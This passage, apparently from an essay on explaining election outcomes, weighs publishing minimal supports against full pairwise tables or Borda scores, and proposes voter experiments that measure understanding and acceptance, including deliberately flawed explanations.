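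Publishing all the pairwise results may also be simpler. Contet and colleagues reply that this gives voters more information than they need, adds no insight and requires expertise to use under the more complicated rules. Their reply is convincing for a tournament with twenty candidates, which has 190 results when a support for the uncovered set contains only 19, but weak for W, whose six comparisons fit in a small table.

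The paper on losing candidates adds that social scientists have found full disclosure is not enough to make people trust decisions made by algorithms. Those studies distinguish between publishing the whole process and giving people a reason for the decision. Officials can do both. Anyone who doubts a support needs the full record to check it, and a losing candidate's supporters may want to look for evidence that the support leaves out.

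The last objection is that supports for rules that use vote counts can contain thousands of votes. Grouping the votes reduces a support to a few numbers, but under Borda the scores are still easier to read. In W, the scores are 11, 8, 7 and 4, while the smallest support shows only that no rival can have more than a's 11 points. The support may help someone who wants to verify the result from as little evidence as possible, but the scores explain it better to most voters.

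Minimal supports are therefore most useful for the top cycle and the uncovered set, because these rules have no scores to publish and a few chains of wins can replace a large table.

### Testing the explanations on voters

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have tested minimal supports on voters. Contet and colleagues left this to future work when they introduced the idea, and in their August 2026 paper on losing candidates they still call for studies of which explanations people prefer. Evidence on arguments from axioms is also limited. In *Automated justification of collective decisions*, Endriss (2022) announced an online system that asked users to rate the justifications it produced. Two years later, in a lecture on the subject, Endriss still said that what makes an explanation good or convincing is an open question that needs careful empirical study.

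A test could adapt the cereal experiment, but it should tell participants the voting rule and use more candidates. Some participants would see only the winner, while others would also see the full table of results or a minimal support, with or without the margin of victory. For rules based on scores, another group should see the scores, since a support is worth publishing only if it improves on them.

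The test should measure understanding separately from acceptance. For example, participants could read the five-line explanation for f and then say whether f would still be in the uncovered set if it had lost to a. The correct answer is yes, because f could still reach a through b. Someone who thinks f needed every win on the list would answer no. This mistake is easy to make, because every result in a minimal support is necessary for that proof even when it is not necessary for the win.

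Participants could also identify the winners of a new tournament, or estimate how many results would have to change for the winner to lose. The second task would show whether people wrongly take a short proof to mean that the victory is secure, and whether publishing the margin corrects this.

Some of the explanations should be wrong. One might leave out a necessary result, and another might state that f beats b and b beats c, when c beats b. Participants with access to the full record should be able to find these errors, and the researchers could measure how often they succeed and how long they take. If incorrect explanations raised acceptance as much as correct ones, the supports would persuade voters without helping them check the result.
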